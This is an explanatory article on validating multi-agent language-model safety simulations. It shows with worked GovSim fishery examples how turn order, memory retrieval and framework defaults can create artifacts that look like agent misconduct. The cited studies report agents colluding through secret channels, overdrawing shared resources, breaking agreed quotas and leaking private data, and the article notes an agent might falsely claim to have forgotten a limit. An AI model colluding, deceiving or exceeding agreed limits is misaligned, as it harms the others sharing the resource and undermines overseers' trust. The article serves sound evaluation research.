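# Validating Multi-Agent LLM Safety Simulations Against Framework Artifacts

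## Multi-agent safety simulations and the software that runs them

A multi-agent safety simulation is an experiment in which several agents act in an artificial world while researchers watch for misbehavior. Each agent is a large language model together with its instructions, persona and memory. The world may be a market, a hospital, a power grid or a lake, and the misbehavior may be collusion, deception or exhausting a resource that all the agents depend on. One complete execution of the experiment is called a run.

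Researchers build these simulations in a framework, a software library such as Concordia, LangGraph or CrewAI. Every framework has an orchestration layer, the code that schedules the agents, assembles what they read and turns their output into events. The framework's developers had to choose many practical details, such as who acts first or how many past events go into a prompt, and any of these can change what the agents do. A study that reports collusion or greed therefore measures the agents and the software together.

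Some hazards arise only between agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists collusion, cascading failures and information leaks among the risks that single-agent evaluations cannot predict. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) opened a secret channel between agents working on a cooperative task. Most of the nineteen models they tested showed some tendency to collude, although agents that planned collusion in text often did not act on the plan. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let four copies of one model draw on a shared energy reserve. The copies preserved the reserve when energy was plentiful and overdrew it when energy was scarce.

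### What a simulation can support

The claims researchers draw from such experiments depend on the software to different degrees. The most modest claim is that a behavior can occur, for example that some agents will collude if they get a private channel. Many studies also report how often the behavior occurs, or rank models by that rate. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Evaluationist purpose and distinguishes it from the Simulationist one, which is to model how real social processes unfold. An Evaluationist needs a fair and repeatable test, while a Simulationist needs the artificial world to resemble the real one in the respects that matter, which is much harder to show.

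Models' safety rankings can depend heavily on the benchmark. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them similarly. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Full agreement would be surprising because the benchmarks covered different risks, but a model's rank on one benchmark does not carry over to another.

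A comparison between two conditions is more reliable than a single rate because both conditions use the same software. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the agents' demand and the decision procedure fixed and varied only how fast the reserve regenerated, so any general effect of the software was present under both abundance and scarcity. However, some software effects can still differ between conditions. For example, a rule for dividing a reserve that is too small to meet every request applies only under scarcity, and its effects would look like effects of scarcity on the agents.

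### The fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Its fishery is a convenient worked example because the arithmetic is simple. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every fisher privately chooses how much to catch, and the software removes all the catches at once. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The catches become public, the fishers talk, and a new month begins. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, which counts as a collapse.

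If S is the stock at the start of a month and C the total catch, the next month starts with

min(100, 2 × (S − C)).

The group can take half the stock and find the same amount a month later. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 tons for each fisher, indefinitely. Small excesses do not stay small. With a constant catch above 50, the shortfall below 100 doubles every month and grows by a further twice the excess, as the stock at the start of each month shows:

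| Total catch per month | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 51 tons | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38 | 0 |
| 55 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 0 | – | – |
| 60 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | – | – | – |

If one fisher takes 11 tons while the other four keep to 10, the lake empties in the sixth month. Agents that see the stock fall may cut back in time, but a software quirk that raises a single catch by one ton can be enough to collapse a lake that would otherwise survive.

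Fishers in the simulation can misbehave in two ways. Over-fishing means catching more than an equal share of the sustainable total, which for each of five fishers is one tenth of the current stock. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) applies a per-head measure of this kind. Breaking a quota means catching more than the limit the fishers agreed on in conversation. Either can happen without the other. If the group agrees on 8 tons each and Kate takes 9 from a full lake, she has broken the quota without over-fishing. If everyone agrees on 12 tons and keeps to it, the fish stock collapses even though no one has broken the quota.

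In 2024 most models failed at GovSim, and the best sustained the resource in just over half of its runs across three versions of the game. Newer results are better but hard to compare. In Borah's main comparison, five of six models sustained a similar pool in every run when all agents had equal power. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight recent models with five agents sharing a 100-unit lake, and only 52.5% of the runs lasted all twelve rounds without an agent starving. That share rose to 75.0% when the agents could write laws and vote on them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two studies used different models. Borah also rewarded each agent with a share of whatever stayed in the pool, while Rehm's agents needed seven units a round to survive. Readers can't tell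 from the published rates how much of the gap comes from the models, the rules or the code.

### One step of a simulation

In the first month of GovSim, John, one of the fishers, has to choose a catch. Six operations connect the state of the lake to the record of his catch, and someone has made a choice at each.

The scheduler determines which agents act, in what order and on what information. In GovSim, all five fishers choose before any catch takes effect, a design Piatti and colleagues used to avoid bias from the order of moves. Concordia offers simultaneous, sequential and asynchronous engines, the last of which lets agents act at any time. Order matters a good deal in games of this type. In one of Borah's variants, a "boss" has the same catch limit as the three "workers" but moves last and sees what they took. GPT-4o-mini sustained the pool in all five runs among equals and in none with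 a boss, whereas GPT-5 sustained it every time in both. Borah imposed that order to study unequal power, but in another experiment it could be a default setting that nobody considered.

Next the software writes the text that John's model will read. GovSim's prompt contains the rules of the lake, the place and date, a list of "key memories" and the question of how much to catch. In the first month the only memory is that the lake holds 100 tons. Later there are many, and a retrieval rule selects which ones to include. Concordia assembles the prompt from components that each supply a piece of context. One component first prompts the model to say what kind of person it is and passes the reply along, so its decision about how much to fish may depend on how it described its character. The framework's developer decides which events an agent reads about, their wording and order, and whether the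 agent reflects before it acts.

The model's answer then depends on the chosen model version, the maximum reply length and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely word, but warned that some randomness remained because neither the software that runs the models nor the outside providers guarantee identical output. They repeated each experiment five times.

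GovSim's fishing simulation needs a number for each agent's catch, but the model answers in prose. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and put its final figure after "Answer:", where a parser can find it. The programmer has to decide what happens when an agent writes "10 to 12 tons" or gives no figure. The program could ask again, stop the run or enter a catch of zero, but entering zero would record a formatting error as restraint.

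Event resolution turns what the agents attempt into what happens in the world. In GovSim, ordinary code does this. If the fishers ask for more fish than the lake holds, the code allocates the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none remain. Other simulations use a game master, a component that narrates the world and decides the outcome of each action. The game master is often itself a language model.

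Last, the software writes memories. GovSim records that John wanted to catch 10 tons and that John caught 10 tons, keeping the intention separate from the result. After the monthly conversation, it also prompts John's model to write down, in a full sentence, anything worth remembering for its plans, and to draw general insights from older notes. Much of what John later reads about the past is therefore the model's own summary. This bears directly on the second form of misbehavior. If the summary omits the quota and the retrieval rule finds no other mention of it, the limit will be missing from John's March prompt. John may then exceed it, and an observer with the full transcript would see a broken promise.

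*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus its harness. "Harness" is software engineers' term for the code around a single model, which builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of state. In a simulation, the framework supplies most of the harness. A sentence such as "the agent over-fished" therefore describes the model and harness together, even if the reader takes it as a remark about the model alone.

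### Three kinds of framework

Frameworks differ most in what determines the next step. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) sorts them by whether the developer, the agents or the environment controls it.

In LangGraph, the developer defines the program's control flow in advance as a graph. The *Graph API* documentation from LangChain, which makes LangGraph, explains that "nodes do the work; edges decide what runs next." Nodes are functions that read a shared state and return updates to it, and nodes that run in parallel belong to the same "super-step". To build the fishery, a developer would make the stock of fish a field in the shared state, give each fisher a node and add another node that subtracts the catches and doubles the remainder. The developer would have to write all the rules of the simulated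 world, because LangGraph has no built-in model of a lake.

CrewAI organizes agents by role. A developer describes each agent in words, lists the tasks and picks a process. According to CrewAI, the sequential process carries out tasks one after another, while in the hierarchical process a manager agent delegates tasks and validates the results. According to CrewAI's *How is task execution handled in the hierarchical process?*, the manager allocates tasks based on the agents' capabilities rather than a list fixed beforehand. The hierarchical process suits office work better than a fishery simulation, where it would add a sixth language model to manage the fishers, with the power to send a catch back for revision. Orogat and colleagues could not retrieve CrewAI's internal delegation prompts, so researchers may not have a complete record of what each agent read.

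Concordia, from Google DeepMind, uses a game master to simulate the environment. Agents send their actions to the game master rather than directly to one another, and it determines the consequences and sends the agents their observations. Vezhnevets and colleagues took the idea from tabletop role-playing games, where one person narrates everything that the players' characters do not decide. Researchers assemble both the game master and the agents from components. They can let the game master's language model generate the outcome of an event such as a fishing trip, make it follow hard-coded arithmetic, or combine the two approaches.

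The choice of framework matters even for a simple task. In a trip-planning exercise using the same model, Orogat and colleagues counted four model calls in LangGraph and seven in CrewAI. However, their three categories simplify how actual programs work. They hold that exactly one party has control in each framework, but an edge in LangGraph may call a language model to choose the next node, which gives the model some of the developer's control, and in CrewAI's sequential process the agents don't decide the order of work. The library's name is therefore only a first hint about who controlled the flow in a given study, and finding out requires checking the configuration.

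### Errors and artifacts

The problem of software shaping results predates language models. Social scientists have long used agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules, to study the patterns that result. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways such a program can mislead its author.

They define an error as a gap between the program the developer believes is running and the one that actually runs. Their example is a loop that should run through all the agents but mistakenly covers only some of them. In the fishery, such a loop might subtract four catches instead of five, and the lake would survive because Luke's catch was never subtracted. Nobody can identify an error from the code alone, because it depends on what the programmer meant to write.

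Galán and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into core ones, which matter for its purpose, and accessory ones, which are there because the program would not run without them. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the developer wrongly considers harmless. The code does what the developer believes it does, but the developer is mistaken about what causes the result. For example, suppose a model places its individuals on a grid of square cells for convenience and produces a striking pattern. If the pattern vanishes on a hexagonal grid, the square cells caused it, not the social rule the researcher set out to study. Some accessory assumptions come from habit or the traditions of a field, and others from the modeling platform.

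Under this definition, an artifact stops being one as soon as someone discovers it. A slightly wider definition is more practical for published simulations, because readers can inspect a program more easily than its author's beliefs. Under the wider definition, an artifact is a result produced by an implementation choice that is not part of the claim being tested, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

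Studies differ in which features of a simulation are part of their claim. In GovSim, for example, agents hold a monthly conversation, and Piatti and colleagues found that agents without it overused the resource by 22%. *Theory of Scene* (2026) rebuilt the game without the conversation as a declared part of its design, so results from that version concern agents that cannot talk. If a programmer had left the conversation out only to save on model calls, and the study had then reported that language models are greedy, that finding would have been an artifact.

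Language models make the diagnosis harder than it was in 2009. In a classical agent-based model, the modeler writes the rule that each individual follows and can, in principle, work out what a small case ought to do. No one writes the rule by which a language model settles on a catch of 12 tons. When the lake collapses, the cause may be the model's dispositions, a bug or some default of the orchestration layer, and the record of catches looks the same in all three cases. Checking the code against its specification will expose a bug but not an artifact, because with an artifact the code and the specification agree. Galán and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment on a different platform and reimplementing the code in another programming language. Both tests change the accessory assumptions while keeping the core ones fixed, to see whether the lake still collapses.

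## Turn order and scheduling

A change of scheduler can decide how long the lake survives even if the fishers behave exactly as before. Suppose all five follow one rule: "take 20% of the stock I see." If they act simultaneously, each sees 100 tons and takes 20, and the lake is empty in the first month. If they act in sequence and each sees what the earlier fishers left, they take 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2 and 8.2 tons. That leaves

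100 × 0.8⁵ = 32.8 tons,

which doubles to 65.5. Each further month multiplies the opening stock by the same factor, 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.655:

| Opening stock (tons) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 100 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sequential | 100 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 28.1 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

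The opening stock stays above the 5-ton limit until month 9. Anyone comparing the two records would probably conclude that the second group showed more restraint, but both groups follow the same policy and only the scheduler differs. The date of the collapse also depends on when the program checks the stock. If it checks after the catches and before the fish regrow, the sequential run ends in month 6, when the fishers leave about 4 tons.

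Sequential action also creates a false difference between the fishers. An equal share of the sustainable catch from a full lake is 10 tons, so in the first month the first four fishers over-fish and the fifth does not. The first takes almost two and a half times as much as the last. If John always goes first and Luke last, John will look greedy because of the turn order.

### Scheduling choices

The information each agent has when it chooses matters more than the order in which a program calls the models. A program can call the five fishers one after another and still treat their choices as simultaneous if every prompt gives the stock at the start of the month and no catch takes effect until all five have answered. In LangGraph, five fisher nodes in parallel would act simultaneously, while five in a chain would act in turn.

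When fishers act in sequence, their order can be fixed or random. A new random order each month gives every fisher the same chance of going first, so the catches of identical fishers even out over many months. Randomizing doesn't change how much fish is left in the lake, though. Five fishers who each take 20% of what they see will leave 32.8 tons in any order.

A random scheduler can draw agents with or without replacement. Without replacement, everyone fishes once a month in shuffled order. With replacement, the program makes five independent draws, so a fisher may come up twice or not at all. A given fisher has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of missing a month. Over a year, each fisher can expect twelve turns with a standard deviation of about three, so nine turns for Kate and fifteen for John would not be unusual. This doesn't affect the stock if everyone follows the same rule. If John takes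 more than the others, the number of turns he gets affects how fast the stock declines. Axtell and co-authors found this kind of difference in activation when they compared two classical agent-based models.

Some simulations have no turns. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an agent that decides when to speak in Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to avoid being voted out. The agent calls a language model once to decide whether to speak and again to write the message. It then waits one second per word, to imitate typing, before posting, and does not revise the text if other messages arrive in the meantime. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, against 4.2 for the human players, so a typical one appeared about eleven seconds after the model wrote it, when the conversation might have moved on.

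The scheduler in that experiment also influenced how much the agent talked. It gave the agent a prompt encouraging it to speak when it had sent less than its share of the messages, and a prompt telling it to hold back when it had sent more. Eckhaus and colleagues found that the agent sent 4.3 messages per daytime phase and humans sent 4.5, but at least part of that similarity must come from the prompts. They also found that the players who talked the most were more likely to be voted out, so a different talkativeness setting might have changed how the agent fared in the game.

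Server delay can set the turn order unintentionally. To speed up a simulation, a developer may send all five requests at once and process the replies as they arrive. The fishers then all see the same stock, but the first to reply gets the first claim on the fish if the lake runs short. In a conversation, the first reply becomes the opening statement. Models that reason at length tend to answer later, so in a group of different models, position would correlate with model, and an effect of speaking order could be mistaken for a difference between models. The order may also change when someone reruns the same code, because a random seed doesn't control how quickly a provider's servers respond.

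### The spatial prisoner's dilemma

Researchers disagreed about synchronous updating long before language models. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the players on a square grid. In every generation each player met its eight neighbors and itself, then copied whichever player in its neighborhood had scored highest. Players scored 1 point for mutual cooperation, more for defecting against a cooperator (1.85 in a standard version), and nothing for meeting a defector. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns, with cooperators making up about 32% of the grid in the standard version. The mathematician Karl Sigmund took the results as evidence that territoriality favors cooperation.

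All the players on that grid changed strategy at the same instant. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that natural social systems seldom have a global clock. They repeated the experiment on a 99-by-99 grid with one defector at the center, keeping the average update rate the same but letting at most one randomly chosen player update at a time. Within about a hundred generations everyone was defecting, and this happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

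The first few moves suggest why. With a temptation of 1.85, the lone defector earns 8 × 1.85 = 14.8 points from its neighbors, while no cooperator can earn more than 9, so all eight neighbors would copy it at their next update. If they switch together, the original defector is surrounded by defectors and earns nothing in the next generation. If only one switches, the original defector still has seven cooperators to exploit and earns 12.95, so it remains the most attractive player to copy.

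Huberman and Glance also tried asynchronous updating with delayed information, so that players acted on old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. The age of the players' information can therefore matter as much as the order and timing of their moves.

The finding holds up, but its scope is narrower than it first appeared, because the scheduler was decisive in a part of the parameter range where almost any change would have been. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, reran the standard version on an 81-by-81 grid and got about 32% cooperation with synchronous updating and none with sequential updating. They cite earlier work by Mukherji and others showing that cooperation disappears even if only about 15% of the players are out of step. However, three other small changes also destroyed cooperation: some random choices of strategy, a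 small payoff for mutual defection, and a rule that players no longer play against themselves. When Izquierdo and colleagues lowered the temptation from 1.85 to 1.3, more than half the players cooperated in the long run with all four changes in place. They credit the point about lower temptation to a series of replies from the original camp, including *Robustness of cooperation* by Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1996).

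Later work found that asynchronous updating can also help cooperation. In Grilo and Correia's earlier simulations, it supported more cooperators under most conditions. Their later paper, *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, compared two rules for copying neighbors while varying the synchrony rate, the probability that each of 2,500 players updates at a given step. Under one rule, a player could sometimes copy a less successful neighbor, and the level of cooperation changed considerably with the synchrony rate. Under the other, a player picked a neighbor at random and copied it only if it had done better, with a probability that grew with the gap. Cooperation then stayed roughly constant at every synchrony rate. The effect of update timing also depends on the game. According to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, spatial structure promotes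 cooperation in the snowdrift game, a milder relative of the prisoner's dilemma, only if players update asynchronously, and inhibits it if they update together.

Grilo and Correia concluded that sensitivity to synchrony depends almost entirely on the rule by which players change strategy. Nobody knows what rule a language model follows in response to its neighbors' catches, so researchers can't predict from theory whether a new scheduler will change a result, or in which direction. They have to run the simulation under both schedulers and compare the results.

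### Order effects among language models

In a sequential debate, several models discuss a question in turn and then vote on the answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one and had them speak in a fixed order for four rounds. They tested ten model pairings on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, with the strong model speaking first and again with it speaking last. To measure influence, they took the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed when asked alone and the group chose one of those two answers. The group chose the strong model's answer on 79.84% of these questions when that model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Group accuracy was 68.78% and 66.43%, respectively.

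A shift of 21 percentage points in influence changed accuracy by little more than two points. A study that recorded only the group's final score could easily miss how much the order had changed the discussion. The effect also depended on persona. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model to be less agreeable while speaking last, it regained 9.55 points of influence. They had no condition in which the agents answered simultaneously, either before or after the first round, so the experiment shows a difference between two speaking orders but not how much either differs from a debate with no order.

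Speaking early isn't always an advantage. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others in which agents wrote their views independently and the researchers varied the order of those views in the prompt. Views placed later had more influence. An early speaker can shape what the others write, but once the views are written, those later in the prompt may carry more weight. A scheduler often changes when an agent speaks and where its view appears in the prompt at the same time.

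*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found an order effect on privacy, which is closer to the concerns of safety research. Five agents, each with a private calendar, had to schedule five meetings with three participants each. They negotiated by message and then submitted their bookings independently. After each meeting, the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted movement toward the truth as lost privacy, with one unit equal to one fully revealed calendar slot. Agents that spoke first lost 4.71 excess units per meeting, and those that spoke later lost 3.78. The difference was statistically significant for six of the seven models and just short of significance for Llama 4 Maverick.

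A plausible reason for the gap is that the first speaker has to propose or rule out times before seeing how much the others will reveal. Yet speaking first made no detectable difference to the quality of the schedule, with an excess cost of rearranging appointments of 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the rest. Turn order can therefore affect leaks without detectably affecting task performance in the same run, so checking for order effects on performance is not enough to rule them out for leaks.

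Both experiments study conversation, not fishing or simultaneous choices about a resource. They are still relevant to the fishery, because agents in a simulation can choose their catches simultaneously but speak in turn. If the first speaker in the monthly discussion has as much influence as the first speaker in a debate, that fisher's opening proposal will strongly affect the quota, and therefore everyone's catch.

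### Reading a schedule from timestamps

Schedules leave traces in the record, which *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used to investigate Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook opened in January 2026 and became famous for posts about machine consciousness and a religion built around crustaceans. The paper investigated whether the agents had come up with these ideas or people had told them what to post. OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents, wakes each one at regular intervals of four hours or more to look at the site and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt an agent at any time.

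Li computed the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the gaps between each agent's posts. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a value of about 0.1, while gaps of half an hour, 9 hours, 1 hour and 20 hours give a value above 1. Li classed the 15.3% of agents below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

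The method is clever, but the classification is weak. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and 82% of the accounts that posted did so too rarely to classify. The main validation relies on a shutdown after which all agents needed new login credentials. Li reports in one place that human-influenced agents came back first, and in another that agents on automatic schedules resumed before their human operators did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are nearly 68 hours apart.

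There is a further difficulty in the measure itself. An agent that wakes on schedule may choose not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation of its gaps is

√(1 − p).

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71, which is in the unclassified middle range. It would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. An agent that a person prompts at the same hour every day would also count as autonomous. Regular timing is evidence of a timer, but there are several explanations for irregular timing.

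Researchers who run their own simulations can avoid this guesswork by logging every time the scheduler calls an agent, including when the agent does nothing. Without that record, an agent that kept quiet looks the same as one that never had a turn. If John broke the quota six times and Kate three times, comparing their rates of misbehavior means little without knowing how many turns each had. Timestamps can also reveal unintended schedules, such as one model's replies always arriving last.

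### Testing for order effects

Any test for order effects needs a log of each agent's place in the turn order. For each action, the log should also record the stock the agent saw, the earlier moves in its prompt, and the times at which the program sent the request, received the reply and applied the result. Zou and colleagues record the speaker order at the start of every round, as well as the exact prompt, the messages waiting for the agent and the response time. Readers can use such a log to determine whether agents really acted simultaneously in a month described as "simultaneous".

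The next step is to counterbalance the order, so that each agent occupies each position equally often. With two players this takes two games. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) ran every pair of models under both move orders for this reason. Five fishers need at least five orders, which can be made by moving the first fisher to the end each time. With this rotation, however, Kate comes directly after John in four of the five orders. If it matters who follows whom, ten suitably chosen orders are enough for every fisher to follow every other equally often. Partial balance limits what one can conclude. The CalBench tasks balanced who spoke first, but later positions were tied to particular seats, so Zou and colleagues had to treat all later speakers as one group.

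Suppose John over-fishes more than Luke in a fixed order. If the difference disappears after counterbalancing, turn position caused it. If it persists, the cause is John's model, persona or memory, or some other part of the software that treats him differently. Counterbalancing cannot show whether the group's result depends on the scheduler. The five 20% fishers leave 32.8 tons in every sequential order but empty the lake when they act simultaneously, so counterbalanced sequential runs alone would never reveal the difference.

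To test whether turn order causes the collapse, researchers have to run a simultaneous version with the same prompts, minus the information that later agents would otherwise have had. If the lake collapses about as often in both versions, the scheduler is an unlikely explanation. If the rates differ clearly, the result depends on what agents know about one another's moves, and researchers have to name the scheduler in any claim about "greedy models" or drop the claim. The simultaneous version is no more neutral than the sequential one. Grilo and Correia point out that both are artificial, since in most populations some decisions overlap and others do not. If the two versions give different results, researchers can run an intermediate one, in which a random subset of the fishers acts at each step, to see whether the result changes gradually or only when everyone moves together.

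Finally, one can regress misbehavior on position. For over-fishing, a simple model is

log-odds of over-fishing = fisher + b × position,

where "fisher" is a separate constant for each of the five and b is the change for each place later in the order. This only works after counterbalancing or randomizing, because in a fixed order John and first place are the same variable. The months of one run also depend on each other, so the analysis has to treat the run as the unit and not count twelve months as twelve independent observations.

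The measured effect of position depends on the choice of outcome. For the 20% fishers in the first month, the catch falls by an average of 2.9 tons per position, but it stays at 20% of the stock each fisher saw. Position therefore affected how much harm each fisher did but not the rule they followed. With language models, it helps to fit the regression both without and with the stock seen. If b shrinks to nearly zero when the stock is included, position probably works through the stock. Otherwise, the agents may be responding to something else, such as the catches of those who went before. The scheduler can affect the results even when the slope is flat. The 20% fishers take the same share at every position, yet the choice between simultaneous and sequential action determines whether any fish remain in February.

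### When order is part of the setting

Turn order is not an artifact if the claim is about turn order. Borah's boss has to move last because the experiment studies that advantage. Similarly, when several assistants arrange a meeting, one of them has to make the first proposal, so the loss of privacy that Zou and colleagues measured may well occur in real use. But the setting does not determine which assistant goes first, so a ranking of models by how much they leak should have each model go first equally often. An estimate of how much a real group leaks should keep the first-proposer role as it is.

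In other cases, whether agents should act simultaneously or in turn depends on the system being simulated. Huberman and Glance asked whether the real system has a clock that makes everyone act together, and the same question applies to the lake. Simultaneous choice is the right model if the boats file their catch plans with a harbor office before a common deadline. If they instead leave one after another and can see how many fish remain, 32.8 tons is the correct result for the 20% rule, and the empty lake is the artifact.

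## Memory retrieval and the wording of what agents read

John's catch depends on the text in his prompt. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the only information John has about earlier months is what the software writes into that text. If the software leaves out the quota, he can keep to it only by luck.

### Memory designs

The simplest design gives the agent the full history, but the prompt grows every month and the quota becomes one line among hundreds. A recent window keeps only the last few rounds or entries, so a quota from January will drop out by spring unless somebody mentions it again. With a summary, a language model condenses the past into a paragraph, which may leave out the quota. Scored retrieval stores every event, rates the stored memories each time the agent acts, and puts the highest-rated ones in the prompt.

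Many simulations combine these designs. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes a fishery in which the program selects ten memories for each prompt, based on recency and the phase of the simulation. One leader's prompt included the group's 5-ton quota twice, once in a summary of the discussion and once as a separate record of the agreement. Such repetition makes later prompts less likely to omit a quota, but it leaves less room for other memories.

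Memory architecture has a large effect on what agents can recall. Using the same language model throughout, Orogat and colleagues measured overall scores on memory tests between 6.1% and 23.8%, depending on the architecture. They also found that no framework had built-in support for controlled revision of stored knowledge. If the fishers lower their quota from 10 tons to 8 in March, a store that only adds entries will hold both figures, and John may retrieve the old one.

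### The Generative Agents scoring rule

Scored retrieval for language-model agents goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents in a simulated town for two days. Each time an agent had to act, the program scored all its memories:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance.

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the program stores it. In the paper's examples, tidying a room rates 2 and asking someone on a date rates 8. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how closely they match. It then rescales each of the three scores so the lowest in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park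 and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and put as many top-ranked memories in the prompt as would fit.

Most retrieval-based memories still use this rule, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), although *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) names ranking by relevance alone as the most widely adopted baseline. That survey also describes a newer method, MemRL, which reranks memories by a learned estimate of how much each contributes to task success. In a fishery where success means a large catch, such a method might learn to leave out memories of the quota.

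Park and colleagues found retrieval failures in their own simulated town. One agent, Rajiv, told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the local election closely, although he had heard about a candidate. Another, Tom, remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party. Of the twelve agents Isabella invited, only five came. Three of the others cited conflicts, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to attend.

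To evaluate the design, Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank agents' interview answers by believability. Agents with full memory ranked highest, and removing reflections, plans or observations lowered the ranking. The experiment did not compare different weights, so it provides no evidence that equal weights are best for that town, let alone for a fishery.

### A missing promise

Suppose the fishers agree on a quota of 8 tons each and John promises to respect it. About four days later he has to choose his catch from a full lake. His store holds three memories, and a simplified program divides the importance rating by 10 and adds up the three numbers without rescaling them:

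| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the lake holds 100 tons | 2 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.09 |
| Joke about Luke's tiny catch | 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.98 |
| Promise to respect the 8-ton quota | 100 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.91 |

If the program retrieves two memories, John reads the stock report and the joke. He may reasonably calculate that five fishers can each take 10 tons without shrinking the stock, and so catch 10. The record then shows that John promised 8 tons and took 10. If the program retrieves three memories, he also reads his promise and can keep it. The model, persona and lake are the same in both cases.

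The number of memories isn't the only setting that matters. Even with two places in the prompt, other reasonable rules give different results:

| Retrieval rule | Memories John reads | Quota in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum without rescaling | Stock report, joke | No |
| Sum with Park and colleagues' rescaling | Stock report, promise | Yes |
| Relevance only | Stock report, promise | Yes |
| Recency only | Stock report, joke | No |
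| Importance only | Promise, joke | Yes |

With rescaling, the stock report scores 2.00, the promise 1.50 and the joke 1.31. If a programmer rebuilds the rule from its formula and overlooks the rescaling step, John will therefore break his promise. Rescaling also allows one new memory to change the order of two old ones, because the highest and lowest values depend on everything in the store.

The decay rate can cause a similar problem. Park and colleagues used 0.995 per hour in a simulation that lasted two days. Over a 30-day month, that rate reduces a memory's recency score to 0.995⁷²⁰, or about 0.03, so recency adds almost nothing to the ranking of memories from the previous month. If a programmer applies the same constant once per month instead, the score falls only to 0.995, and recency hardly affects the ranking.

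### Telling forgetting from defection

A retrieval log shows whether John could have known about the quota. For every decision, it should record the candidate memories with their separate scores, which memories the program selected, and the final prompt. When John exceeds the quota, researchers can check whether the quota was in his prompt, in his memory store but not his prompt, or in neither because the software never saved it. The violation may be deliberate defection only if the quota was in his prompt.

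For example, ten full runs of the fishery contain 600 decisions. Suppose 40 of them exceed the quota, a rate of 6.7%. The log might break down like this:

| | Decisions | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota in the prompt | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Quota missing | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Three quarters of the apparent promise-breaking came from agents whose prompts didn't contain the promise. The ten remaining cases still need checking, since a model can overlook a line in a long prompt. A missing quota also doesn't prove that retrieval caused the violation, because the agent might have taken the same catch anyway. The log can also expose a lie, for example if John tells the others that he forgot the limit when it was in his prompt.

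If a company deploys agents with the same memory system, they may well forget real limits and exceed them. But the remedy would be better retrieval, and the violations would be weak evidence about the model's honesty.

### Persona format in the prisoner's dilemma

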